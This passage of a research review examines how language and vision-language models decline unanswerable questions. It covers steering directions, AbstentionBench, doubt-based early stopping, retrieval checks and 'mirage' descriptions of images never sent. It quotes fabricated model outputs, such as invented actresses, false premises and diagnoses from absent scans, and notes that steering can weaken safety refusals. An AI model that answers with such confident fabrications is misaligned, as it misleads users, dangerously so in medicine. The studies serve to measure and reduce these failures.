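If a model's tendency to decline can be adjusted, doing so might reduce needless "I don't know" replies without affecting safety refusals. Itai and colleagues tested this with their matched pairs of requests, such as the ones about *Starlight Reverie* and *Pride and Prejudice*. For each of three reasons to decline (an ambiguous question, missing knowledge and a harmful request), they took 64 pairs and subtracted the average internal vector for the acceptable requests from the average for those the model should decline. They scaled the result to length 1 and called it an abstention direction. Adding it should make the model decline more often, and subtracting it less often.

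Adding the ambiguity direction to Qwen3 4B worked best in the middle layers. The model first answered 1940 to the question "When was the bill introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance?" With the direction added, it responded with a question about which bill the user meant.

The directions also affected one another. The model had no record of a character called Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, and at first it expressed uncertainty about who played the part. After the researchers subtracted the direction for harmful requests, it fabricated an actress named Emily Lacey.

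Changing the ambiguity direction affected refusals for missing knowledge but not safety refusals, whereas changing either of the other two directions affected all three kinds. Itai and colleagues warn that trying to reduce over-abstention could therefore accidentally weaken a model's safety behaviour.

The directions overlapped only slightly. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For the most effective directions, it was 0.19 between missing knowledge and safety, 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and safety. Random directions in this model would typically be within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is more than chance, but even the closest pair is 79 degrees apart.

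Son and colleagues found much closer agreement between knowledge and safety refusals, with peak similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 in six models. Their method probably explains much of the difference. They wrote both kinds of request on the same topic and in the same format, and kept only cases where every model declined both. The directions they found may therefore reflect that a model is about to refuse, more than why.

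They also trained simple classifiers on one kind of refusal and tested them on the other. Classifiers trained on safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but those trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would get 50%. Signals specific to each kind appeared mainly in the later layers. Models that learned knowledge refusals before safety refusals kept their general abilities, while the reverse order substantially reduced them.

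### Control or knowledge

Nguyen and colleagues describe fabrication as a failure of control rather than knowledge, in which the model has information that a question is unanswerable but doesn't act on it. Simhi and colleagues found a related failure, in which models gave wrong answers to questions they answered correctly under another prompt. If Nguyen and colleagues are right, making better use of information the model already has could prevent many fabrications without teaching it new facts.

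The margin supports a modest version of this claim. A model that ranks questions well but puts the cut-off in the wrong place has a control problem that a designer can fix by moving the cut-off. But an AUROC of 0.81 describes the questions as a group, so it does not show that the model had a warning signal for each of the 27% that it leaned towards answering. Some of those may have looked answerable at every stage, and a better control mechanism would not have helped with them.

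The Karpathy example fits the control account poorly. Features for known answers were active when Claude had no correct answer to give, so Claude had a wrong signal rather than ignoring a correct one.

Cheang and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. In their experiments, errors driven by a familiar association, such as saying Barack Obama was born in Chicago, passed through the network much as correct facts did. Errors about unfamiliar people did not, and the internal vectors for those people's names were up to about 5% shorter. The models they trained to decline refused 82% of the unfamiliar cases but only 33% of the association-driven ones. A control mechanism that reads these signals would therefore be more useful for obscure subjects than for confident errors about famous ones.

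Nguyen and colleagues left out wrong answers to answerable questions, so they tested neither kind of error. Their questions were also designed to be unanswerable, so a classifier could learn how people who build a data set make questions unanswerable, as well as how the model represents its own ignorance. The classifier's success on new question sets suggests that it learned more than the patterns of one set, but those sets were also built from unanswerable questions.

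Most of this evidence comes from small open models, because these experiments require access to a model's internal workings. Anthropic's study is the exception, but it examined only a few prompts in detail. A measure based on the first word of a reply is also hard to apply to reasoning models, which may write thousands of words before they answer. Steering does not have that limitation, and in Itai and colleagues' tests on Qwen3 4B, its effects were nearly the same with the reasoning mode on and off. In the Pledge of Allegiance example, the model's reasoning mentioned the ambiguity before the final answer asked for clarification.

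## Questions that cannot be answered: AbstentionBench

A vet prescribes a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram of body weight, and the owner asks a chatbot how much to give. The chatbot cannot work out the dose because the owner has not said what the dog weighs. *AbstentionBench*, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta released in June 2025, tests how models handle questions like this. It contains more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets, including web searches, moral dilemmas, and medical and mathematical problems. In three of the maths and science sets, the researchers made questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. The benchmark also includes answerable questions, so it can detect when models abstain but should have answered.

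The table shows the six types of unanswerable question, with replies from two open models, Qwen2.5 32B and OLMo 7B.

| Problem | Example | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | Qwen: nobody has decided yet |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | OLMo: he began it in 1938 |
| Outdated knowledge | Which president most recently ran for re-election and lost? | OLMo: President Hillary Clinton, in 2016 |
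| Subjective matter | Who is the most innovative inventor alive? | Qwen: it depends on the criteria, followed by several names |
| Missing details | A counsellor advised Betty and James. Which of them wants to study science or engineering? | OLMo: Betty, with an invented quotation as proof |
| Unclear intent | When did we last miss the NCAA tournament? | Qwen: which team do you mean? |

### How a model judges abstention

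Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, classifies each reply as an abstention or not. Its instructions define an abstention as a reply that admits ignorance, expresses real uncertainty, asks for clarification or points out a fault in the question. To check the judge, three of the researchers labelled 300 replies by hand. On the half they kept for the final test, its labels matched theirs 88% of the time. It missed 17% of the real abstentions, and 14% of the replies it labelled as abstentions were not. These errors nearly cancel in the total count, giving about 97 reported abstentions for every 100 real ones, but they may not cancel for every model or type of question.

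The judge also sees a label for whether the model should have abstained, and is told that the label may be wrong. If the judge still relied on the label in doubtful cases, every model would look better than it is.

### Model size and reasoning training

The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. The table gives average recall for nine of the 20 models, along with their accuracy on answerable questions.

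| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| o1 | 80% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| The same, with reasoning training (R1 Distill) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| The same, with reasoning training (s1.1) | 80% | 43% |

Making Llama 3.1 fifty times larger raised recall by only 2 points. Recall varied much more between datasets, from almost perfect on one set of questions about unknowable facts to almost zero on medical questions that left out the patient's details. The models rarely declined answerable questions.

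Reasoning training lowered recall by 20 percentage points for Llama and 28 for Qwen. Kirichenko and colleagues report the average drop as 24%, but they mean percentage points, and the relative drop is about 35%. Recall fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects on which such training concentrates, which fits the results of *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. But this finding rests on only two pairs of models. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 matched ordinary models with 66% recall, although the researchers had no version of it without reasoning training for comparison.

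AbstentionBench also tested Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Training on human preferences raised average recall by 10 points. The next stage, reinforcement learning with checkable answers, lowered it by only 1 or 2 points, so that stage alone does not necessarily cause a large drop.

A long system prompt describing when a model should not answer raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models, with little loss of precision. Kirichenko and colleagues consider the prompt useful in practice but doubt that it makes models better at reasoning about uncertainty.

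### Doubt in the reasoning, certainty in the reply

One of the altered maths questions asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding when it is 3 metres above the ground. It lists four possible answers but gives neither the ladder's length nor any speed. In its reasoning, s1.1 wrote that the length was missing and that the user might have forgotten it. It then tried lengths of 5, 3√2 and 6 metres, and later assumed option B was correct and looked for numbers that would fit. It found no solution, but its final reply was "6√2 B".

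A model writes its reasoning and reply as one continuous text, but the reply may not reflect doubts expressed in the reasoning. If training rewards only a correct final answer, a model can express doubt in its reasoning without penalty but gets no reward for abstaining. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. This failure resembles the weak late correction in the commit-abstain circuit.

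The test procedure may have made the problem look worse. Kirichenko and colleagues stopped the reasoning after 4,000 tokens and inserted the words "Final Answer" before the reply, which encourages a definite answer. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, while its abstention stayed level or got worse. o1 showed no steady trend. On science questions, its recall was 63% at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

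Counting doubts in the reasoning as abstentions is only a partial solution. When the judge read the reasoning as well as the reply, recall rose but precision fell, because these models also express doubt about questions they can answer.

### Stopping when doubts pile up

A program can instead stop a model that expresses doubt unusually often. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared model reasoning on 400 sound maths problems with reasoning on the same problems after removing information. They used the differences to compile a list of 102 phrases that signal doubt, such as "impossible to determine". Their program counts these phrases as the model writes and checks the count every 250 tokens.

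A designer needs only sound problems to set the cut-off. One version, Maxwise, divides the number of phrases so far by the number of tokens so far and records the highest value for each sound problem. With 99 problems and a 5% limit on false alarms, the cut-off is the 95th lowest of those values. As in conformal abstention, the limit holds only if new sound problems resemble the calibration problems.

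The other version, called Renewal, compares the number of phrases N after t tokens with the number expected for a sound problem:

Z = (N − t/μ) / √(tσ²/μ³).

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gaps between phrases in sound problems. If both are 200 tokens, the first 1,000 tokens should contain about 5 phrases. A trace with 12 has a Z of 3.1. With 20 checks and a 5% limit, the corrected cut-off is about 2.8, so the program stops the model.

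The table shows how often each method worked on four sets of unanswerable maths problems, averaged over 12 reasoning models. The first two rows count replies that abstained, and the other rows count stops.

| Method | GSM-MC | UMWP | MiP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 7% | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| Prompt to answer only if confident | 5% | 10% | 0% | 12% |
| Stop unusually long reasoning | 32% | 9% | 62% | 40% |
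| Renewal | 70% | 47% | 71% | 66% |
| Maxwise | 71% | 49% | 73% | 75% |

Renewal wrongly stopped at most 4% of sound problems on any set and Maxwise at most 6%, while the length limit stopped up to 21%. A classifier that read the internal vectors of Qwen3 14B caught more unanswerable problems on MiP and MMLU, but it also stopped about 40% of the sound ones. The phrases carried over better to unfamiliar problems.

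The program cannot help when a model is not uncertain or when its written reasoning does not show the uncertainty. It also did worse on UMWP because many models finished reasoning before the first check at 250 tokens. Stopping the model does not by itself produce a useful reply, so the designer still has to decide whether the system should decline or ask for the missing information.

### An option to abstain in medical exams

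Multiple-choice tests avoid the need to interpret replies, because "abstain" can be one of the options. *Knowing When to Abstain* gave models about 2,000 medical exam questions in four versions, with or without this option and with or without a key fact. GPT-4.1-mini chose which fact to remove and rewrote the question without it.

Human annotators then judged 49 altered questions and decided that a clinician would defer or ask for more information on 38 of them. The Qwen models in this check abstained on only seven questions, five of them among the 38, so they answered 33 that they should have declined. The prompt may have contributed, since models were told that one option was correct and asked to make their best effort to select it. Turning on Qwen's thinking mode slightly reduced abstention.

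The benchmark's finding that an abstain option increases uncertainty is harder to interpret. The researchers measured uncertainty by how many options a conformal method had to keep for the right answer to be among them 90% of the time. This number can rise simply because the abstain option gives the method one more option to keep.

### When the answer should come from documents

Many chatbots search a collection of documents and answer from what they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A wrong answer may mean that the documents lacked the information or that the model misused it. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated these causes in *Sufficient Context*. They call the context sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. For example, if the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris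 in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

This test does not require knowing the right answer, so a system can apply it during use. Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. But sufficient documents can still be wrong, so an answer that passes the test can be false.

Larger models such as GPT-4o usually answered correctly when the context was sufficient, but often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining when it was not. Smaller models often fabricated answers or abstained even with sufficient context. Leading models still answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases where the context was insufficient. They may have known the answer already or combined a partial clue with what they knew. A system that declined whenever the context was insufficient would lose those correct answers.

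Joren and colleagues therefore used a small separate model that takes as input the main model's confidence and whether the context is sufficient. If two answers have the same confidence, the system can keep the one with sufficient documents and withhold the other. Adding sufficiency raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. Fine-tuning was less successful, because it made a Mistral model abstain more often but also give fewer correct answers.

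### Searching for an answer that does not exist

A model that can search may keep looking when it should decline to answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%.

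Hermes3 3B, a small model, accounts for most of the loss. It fell from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the other eight models lost an average of about 2.5 points and gained nearly 13 points in accuracy. For most of those eight, the benefits of search outweighed the harm if a wrong answer and a missed one are treated as equally bad. However, the average cost per correct response doubled with search. For most models, the most expensive outcome was answering an unanswerable question, because they kept searching.

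The retrieved documents strongly affected whether the models abstained. When all of them seemed to support an answer, the models abstained correctly on only 16% to 20% of unanswerable questions, compared with 89% to 99% when all of them suggested that no answer existed. Documents warning that there was no answer made up only 13% to 22% of those retrieved for these questions, since people write far more about what is known than about what is unknown. Adding artificial warnings to the collection raised correct abstention by only 3.6 points.

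Prompts that gave examples of good abstentions worked better, raising the average for six models from 50.2% to 63.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.6%. GPT-4o mini became less likely to abstain after a series of answerable questions earlier in the conversation.

### Instructions and an outside gate

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared an instruction to abstain with a "structural gate", a program outside the model that blocks poorly supported answers. The gate calculates

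support deficit = 1 − (A + P + C)/3.

A is the agreement among three answers, P is how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded, and C is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the documents. The gate blocks any answer with a deficit above 0.55.

The test used 50 questions and three older OpenAI models. In ten of the questions, two documents contradicted each other. GPT-4o tended to pick one side and repeat it, and the gate let seven of those ten answers through. Values as low as 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26 for A, P and C still give a deficit of 0.54, which is just low enough to pass. The instruction caught all ten conflicts, but it also made GPT-4o decline one of the ten answerable questions, which the gate did not block.

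Hintsanen concludes that both methods were needed to nearly eliminate fabrication. The results do not support this for GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, which each scored 98% both with the instruction alone and with the two methods combined. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 94% with the instruction alone and 96% with the combination, a difference of one question.

The gate was more useful when GPT-3.5 Turbo received 100 questions without any documents. The model abstained on 62 questions with the instruction and on all 100 with the gate. But this test counted every answer as a fabrication, even a true one from the model's memory. The combined system also needs about 22 model calls per question.

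### Changing the names in the evidence

A gate that measures consistency can fail when the documents are contradictory or when a name is familiar to the model. If asked who runs P&G, for example, a model may give a name from its training data even if the documents never mention the chief executive. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with a program that replaces the names of people, places and organisations in the question and documents with invented ones, so that Los Angeles might become "Nova". The program then asks the model the question again and translates any invented names in the answer back. If the original answer came from the documents, the new one should match it.

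The program does this three times and keeps the original answer only if at least two of the new answers agree with it. In one example, the question is which position Gareth Bale played in his final season. The document says only that he spent much of his career as a winger. The model originally answered "winger" and gave the same answer in all five samples of a standard consistency check. With invented names, it answered "winger" once and twice reported that there was no information, so the system abstained.

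With GPT-5.1, Twin Worlds abstained on 70% of a set of unanswerable questions. A check for sufficient context alone abstained on 71%, but it also declined 14% and 50% of the questions in two answerable sets, while Twin Worlds declined less than 1% of each. Nguyen and colleagues report a much larger advantage on 200 hard cases, where Twin Worlds abstained on 71%, the sufficiency check on 11% and the consistency check on 9%. However, they selected those cases because both of the other methods favoured answering, so those two were almost certain to do poorly.

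The method depends on names, so it does not suit arithmetic or procedural instructions. It also tests whether an answer follows from the documents, not whether it is true. A model that correctly named P&G's chief executive from memory would fail, and Joren and colleagues' results suggest such correct answers are common. Rejecting them makes sense for a system that must cite its evidence, but less so for a general chatbot.

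### Stated assumptions and corrected premises

Treating abstention as the right response to a faulty question can undervalue more helpful replies. For the ladder question, a model could explain that the length and a speed are missing, then give an example. If the ladder is 5 metres long and its foot slides outwards at 1 metre per second, the top falls at 4/3 metres per second. The user could then substitute the real numbers. The best reply to the question about Orwell is that Mark Twain wrote *Tom Sawyer*.

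AbstentionBench accepts many replies of this kind. Its judge counts "Leopards don't have wings" as an abstention when the question is whether winged leopards fly faster than birds. It also accepts separate answers for each meaning of an ambiguous question, and approximate answers with a warning that they may be out of date. The judge's instructions do not mention stated assumptions, but the ladder reply would probably pass because it identifies the missing details. The over-searching study defines abstention similarly.

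Other tests are stricter about what counts as abstention. The medical benchmark counts only the abstain option, and Hintsanen's test without documents counts only replies that begin with the word "ABSTAIN". In the commit-abstain experiments, a reply correcting the false premise about Labour's key figures counted as an error. The same reply can therefore raise a model's score on one benchmark and lower it on another.

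AbstentionBench's generous scoring can credit fabricated answers, because its judge ignores accuracy when deciding whether a reply is an abstention. For example, a model that rejected a false premise about who wrote *Tom Sawyer* could get credit for abstaining even if it then named Charles Dickens as the author.

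## Images that were never supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent questions about images to several vision-language models, which accept both images and text, without attaching the images. When asked what type of tissue was on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and pointed to the filtering units, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle and described the branching fibres.

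Asadi and colleagues use the term "mirage reasoning" for cases where a model describes an image it never received, shows no doubt, and bases its answer on the description. They distinguish this from ordinary hallucination, such as adding an object to a real photograph, because in a mirage the whole premise of the conversation is false. The final answer can still be right, so checking answers will not reliably expose the problem.

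### The Phantom-0 test

Phantom-0 is a set of 200 questions in 20 categories, including X-rays, birds, circuit diagrams and handwriting. The researchers sent each question as text alone, through APIs. They used GPT-5 to classify the replies, and counted a reply as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty.

The models included GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Averaged over the categories, they produced mirages, or descriptions of images that were never supplied, more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate with the number BYR 3342 and a crowd of exactly 98 people.

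Small changes to the prompt made mirages much more common. Many tests of vision-language models include an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence. With that instruction, most of the models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The line "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rates sharply. Consumer chatbots detected missing images more often than the developer versions did, but adding the same line removed most of that advantage. An application that adds such a line automatically could therefore cause mirages when an upload fails.

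The 60% figure is approximate. Some questions, such as one about the phase of the moon, make sense without an image, so the researchers added "Answer based on the image" to them. This may have raised the figure, because the wording resembles an instruction they found to increase mirages. However, the judge did not count hedged descriptions of non-existent images, which may have lowered it.

The medical replies were as detailed as the others. Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed an acute stroke from a brain scan that did not exist. To look for a pattern, Asadi and colleagues asked it to describe and diagnose five types of image, 200 times each: a skin mole, a heart trace, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology image. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but replies naming a disease outnumbered them. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate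 treatment.

This test covered one model, which was told that an image was attached and was asked for a final diagnosis, so the result is weak evidence of how often patients would get such replies. A false all-clear is also dangerous, and GPT-5 gave one when it reported no acute abnormality on a chest X-ray that nobody had sent.

### Test scores without the pictures

Asadi and colleagues then gave four models the questions from six standard tests of visual understanding, two of them about videos, with and without the images or videos. They divided each model's accuracy without the visual material by its accuracy with it. This ratio averaged between 70% and 80% for each model, and between 60% and 99% for each test.

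These ratios include lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, random guessing gets about 50% right, so a model with 75% accuracy with images would have a ratio of 67% even if it only guessed without them. The table therefore gives the accuracies for three of the tests. Those without images are calculated from the published counts. The last column comes from a filter called B-Clean.

| Test | Model | With images | Without images | With images, after B-Clean |
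|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 67.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 68.2% |
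| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 72.8% |

Without images, the models still scored far above random guessing, even on MMMU-Pro, whose designers had already removed questions that text-only models could solve. But Asadi and colleagues overstate the result when they write that accuracy without images always exceeded the gain from adding them. For Gemini 3 Pro, the images added 36.7 points to a score of 32.1% on MicroVQA and 39.9 points to a score of 37.9% on MedXpertQA.

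In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large set of chest X-ray questions, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it outperformed every leading vision-language model they compared and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns specific to this test, such as which answers tend to follow which phrasings. The model could not read X-rays, so its performance discredits the test as a measure of vision.

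GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three tests in the table when the prompt told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, the model did better without the warning in 23 and worse in 5. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model is more cautious when openly guessing and uses only obvious clues in the question. They suggest that when it proceeds as if it had an image, it also draws on patterns it learned from similar questions and invents visual details to match the answer. They acknowledge that they are inferring this from the model's behaviour. The prompt also asked the model to write a reason for its choice, which may have affected the scores. Whatever the cause, asking models to guess is a common way to find questions that don't need their images, and it will miss some of them.

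B-Clean runs every model being compared without the images, and without warning that they are missing, then deletes each question that at least one model gets right. It deleted about three quarters of each test, leaving 240 questions in MicroVQA, 514 in MedXpertQA and 428 in MMMU-Pro. An optional step trains a text-only model on the deleted questions and removes any remaining questions that model can answer.

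The filter also deletes questions that models answered correctly by luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions. The remaining questions are biased too, because every model got all of them wrong without the image and will be wrong again wherever adding the image does not change its answer. This helps explain how GPT-5.1 could score 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. Asadi and colleagues therefore advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part. Even those comparisons can be fragile. The second- and third-placed models swapped places on two tests, although only 1 or 2 points separated them.

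### Confidence that comes from the wording

Software can check whether a message has an attachment before the model receives it, whereas a confidence score can fail to show that an image is missing. In an application that reads X-rays, where every question needs an image, the attachment check would be enough to stop replies that describe images the user never supplied. A general chatbot would also have to recognise which questions need an image.

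Suppose people ask "Is there a fracture?" about many X-rays, and the answer is "no" for 90% of them. A model that ignores the X-rays can say "no" every time with 90% confidence and be perfectly calibrated. With an error penalty of L = 3, the confidence threshold for answering is 75%, so the system never abstains and misses every fracture.

Ordinary training does little to prevent this, according to Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. They compare the lowest training error possible for a model that uses the image with the lowest possible for one that ignores it. The difference is

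I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where A is the answer, V the image, Q the question and H the entropy. If the image settles the answer, the last term is zero. The difference is then 0.69 nats when "yes" and "no" are equally common, 0.33 when 90% of answers are "no", and 0.06 when 99% are. The more predictable the answers, the less a model gains by using the image. The training data also lack blank and mismatched images, so a confident answer to one of those never counts as an error.

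Much of the earlier work on abstention aimed for correct answers, regardless of what they were based on. In *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2022), Whitehead and colleagues measured how many questions a system could answer within a 1% error limit, and trained a separate selector to estimate whether each answer was correct. Such a selector would probably accept the "no" in the fracture example, because it estimates only whether the answer is correct.

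*Unsolvable Problem Detection*, by Miyai and colleagues, came closer to the problem of mirages. It used multiple-choice questions that a model should decline because the right option was missing, the options did not fit the question, or the image did not match the question. The researchers created the mismatched images by shuffling which image went with which question within a test. A file check cannot detect such a mismatch, because the message does contain an image.

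*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested whether confidence methods could detect when an image doesn't match the question. It took questions from ten datasets covering medicine, documents, academic subjects and video, and paired each with its own image, a wrong image from the same dataset, a wrong image from another dataset, and a black rectangle. The table gives each score's AUROC for separating matching images from the others. The scores that needed a vision-language model used Qwen2.5-VL 7B. The samples differed between rows, so small differences in AUROC mean little.

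| Score | Overall | Wrong image, same set | Wrong image, other set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency when reworded | 0.550 | 0.545 | 0.555 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.606 | 0.601 | 0.611 |
| Model's own label for the image | 0.824 | 0.760 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of image and question | 0.870 | 0.795 | 0.945 |
| Combined detector | 0.918 | 0.876 | 0.961 |

Semantic entropy did little better than chance, even with 11 sampled answers per question, because a question's wording alone can make the answers agree. The better methods examined the image before accepting an answer.

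### Comparing answers with and without the image

Asadi and colleagues also suggest checking a model by asking the question again without the image. If a model's answers do not change, it is probably not using the image. They report that MARCUS, a heart-diagnosis system, applies this idea along with reworded questions and produced no mirages, although its component models did.

For a single answer, the comparison is harder to interpret. Ahmed and colleagues define the "evidence advantage" of an image as

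log P(answer | question, image) − log P(answer | question, blank image).

In the fracture example, suppose an X-ray of a healthy bone raises the probability of "no" from 90% to 98%, an advantage of ln(0.98/0.90) = 0.09. An X-ray of a broken bone that raises "yes" from 10% to 98% has an advantage of 2.28. The model used both images correctly, but a system that required a large advantage would reject the healthy result. A check that rejects answers that stay the same when the image is removed has the same weakness, since the most likely answer without the image is often the right one.

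A changed answer does not prove that the model used the image either. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) labelled a reply mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and not mirage-like if the model then said it couldn't answer. It labelled the case ambiguous if the model gave a different answer, because the image may have informed the original reply or merely triggered a different invention. Comparing replies this way also requires a second reply to every question.

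Ben-Levi and colleagues tried to detect mirage-like replies from the model's internal vectors instead. They collected pairs of replies to slightly different wordings of the same question about the same image, where only one reply was mirage-like. A simple classifier was right 72% of the time for Ovis2.5 2B and 61% for Qwen3-VL 32B, compared with 50% for guessing.

They suspect that mirages have two causes. In some cases the question's wording alone suggests the answer. In others the model forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there, and removing revealing questions from the training data would not prevent that. The evidence is indirect. The classifiers did best on radiology questions, whose wording contains few clues, and worse on tests with more clues in the text.

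### Checking whether the image fits the question

Miah and colleagues' own method uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in the same space. It divides the image into patches and, at each layer of CLIP, measures how similar the closest-matching patches are to the question. If the image is relevant, the similarity should rise towards the later layers. The method's score is a weighted sum of the final similarity, which counts for half, and three measures of that rise. This resembles the OOD scores used for summaries, but it compares the image with the question rather than with training data. Detecting a mix-up between patients requires such a comparison, because the wrong patient's chest X-ray still resembles the training data.

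The extra measures may not be worth including. Similarity alone, computed with a newer model, SigLIP, ranked images better than the weighted sum did. The two performed almost equally well in the combined detector, which also uses the vision-language model's own label and a test for blank images. The additional checks took about 0.17 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for the vision-language model's reply.

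The next table shows the share of blank or wrong images that resulted in mirages. Miah and colleagues divide the number of mirages by all examples, including those with the right image, so these figures are four thirds of theirs. The middle column shows results with a prompt to classify the image before answering.

| Model | Plain question | Classify first | Combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% | 8% |
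| Kimi K3 | 92% | 16% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 98% | 13% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 99% | 81% | 8% |

The stronger models could often recognise a bad image when the prompt told them to check, but seldom did so otherwise. Gemma mostly failed even with the instruction. (Another table in the paper lists Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 in place of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, so there is some doubt about the versions.)

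The first column probably exaggerates the problem. A judge marked those replies without knowing what the image showed, so an accurate description of the wrong image counted as a mirage. Ahmed and colleagues gave their judge a caption of the image and found a mirage rate of 45% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B on blank and wrong images, while Miah and colleagues' figure for the same model works out at 98%.

The detector correctly sorted 91% of the examples in the sets with videos or several images, although most of its checks used only the first image or frame. It was weakest on chest X-rays, where the CLIP score did not distinguish the right X-ray from another one (AUROC 0.497). A relevance score also cannot show that the answer is correct.

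### Training on blank and wrong images

Ahmed and colleagues developed TIDE, a method that trains models to decline a question when the right image is missing. The first stage trains the component that passes image information to the language model, so that the right image matches a question better than other images do. The second stage shows the model each question with four different images: the right one, a black one, a wrong one from the same field and a wrong one from another field. The model is trained to answer when it has the right image and to decline in the other three cases.

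The researchers repeated the second stage on Qwen2.5-VL 7B with different training data to find out which examples mattered. The three middle columns give the share of bad images that led to a mirage.

| Training examples | Black | Wrong, same field | Wrong, other field | Valid images declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
| Right images only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
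| Right and black images | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 91% | 72% | 69% | 0% |
| All four kinds | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |

Ordinary training on valid examples made mirages almost universal. Adding black images taught the model to decline only those. Training it to decline unanswerable questions about valid images carried over poorly to bad images. The model needed wrong images in its training data to learn to decline when the image was wrong. Images picked at random worked about as well as the structured mixture.

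With both stages, the mirage rate fell for all ten models tested, from a range of 45–88% to a range of 3–18%. On MMStar, a set of questions not used in training, it fell from 38% to 5% with no loss of accuracy. Human annotators found that the judge labelled too many replies as mirages, so the true rates were probably lower both before and after.

The training also increased over-abstention, by an amount that varied unpredictably. Four Qwen2.5-VL 7B models, trained identically except for their random seeds, declined between 3.5% and 25% of valid images, up from 2.6% before training. One training run of InternVL3 8B cut mirages to 3%, but the resulting model declined 44% of valid images and its accuracy dropped from 53% to 36%. The designer can reduce over-abstention after training by making the first token of the refusal less likely. For one Qwen run, this cut wrongly declined images from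 29% to 10% but raised mirages to 10%.

With a filter based on SigLIP similarity, the mirage rate was 6%, the same as for one trained Qwen model. The filter declined slightly fewer valid images, 26% compared with 29%. But the trained model answered 45% of valid questions correctly, compared with 38% for the filtered model, because training can improve answers and a filter can only withhold them. Telling the original model to abstain when the image did not support an answer cut mirages to 7%, but the model declined 38% of valid images.

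### Whether newer models still do it

Asadi and colleagues noted that some newer versions had higher mirage rates than their predecessors. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* presents this as a general tendency in which better language skills make the problem worse. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, however, larger models had lower rates. Ahmed and colleagues measured 45%, 39% and 28% for models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters.

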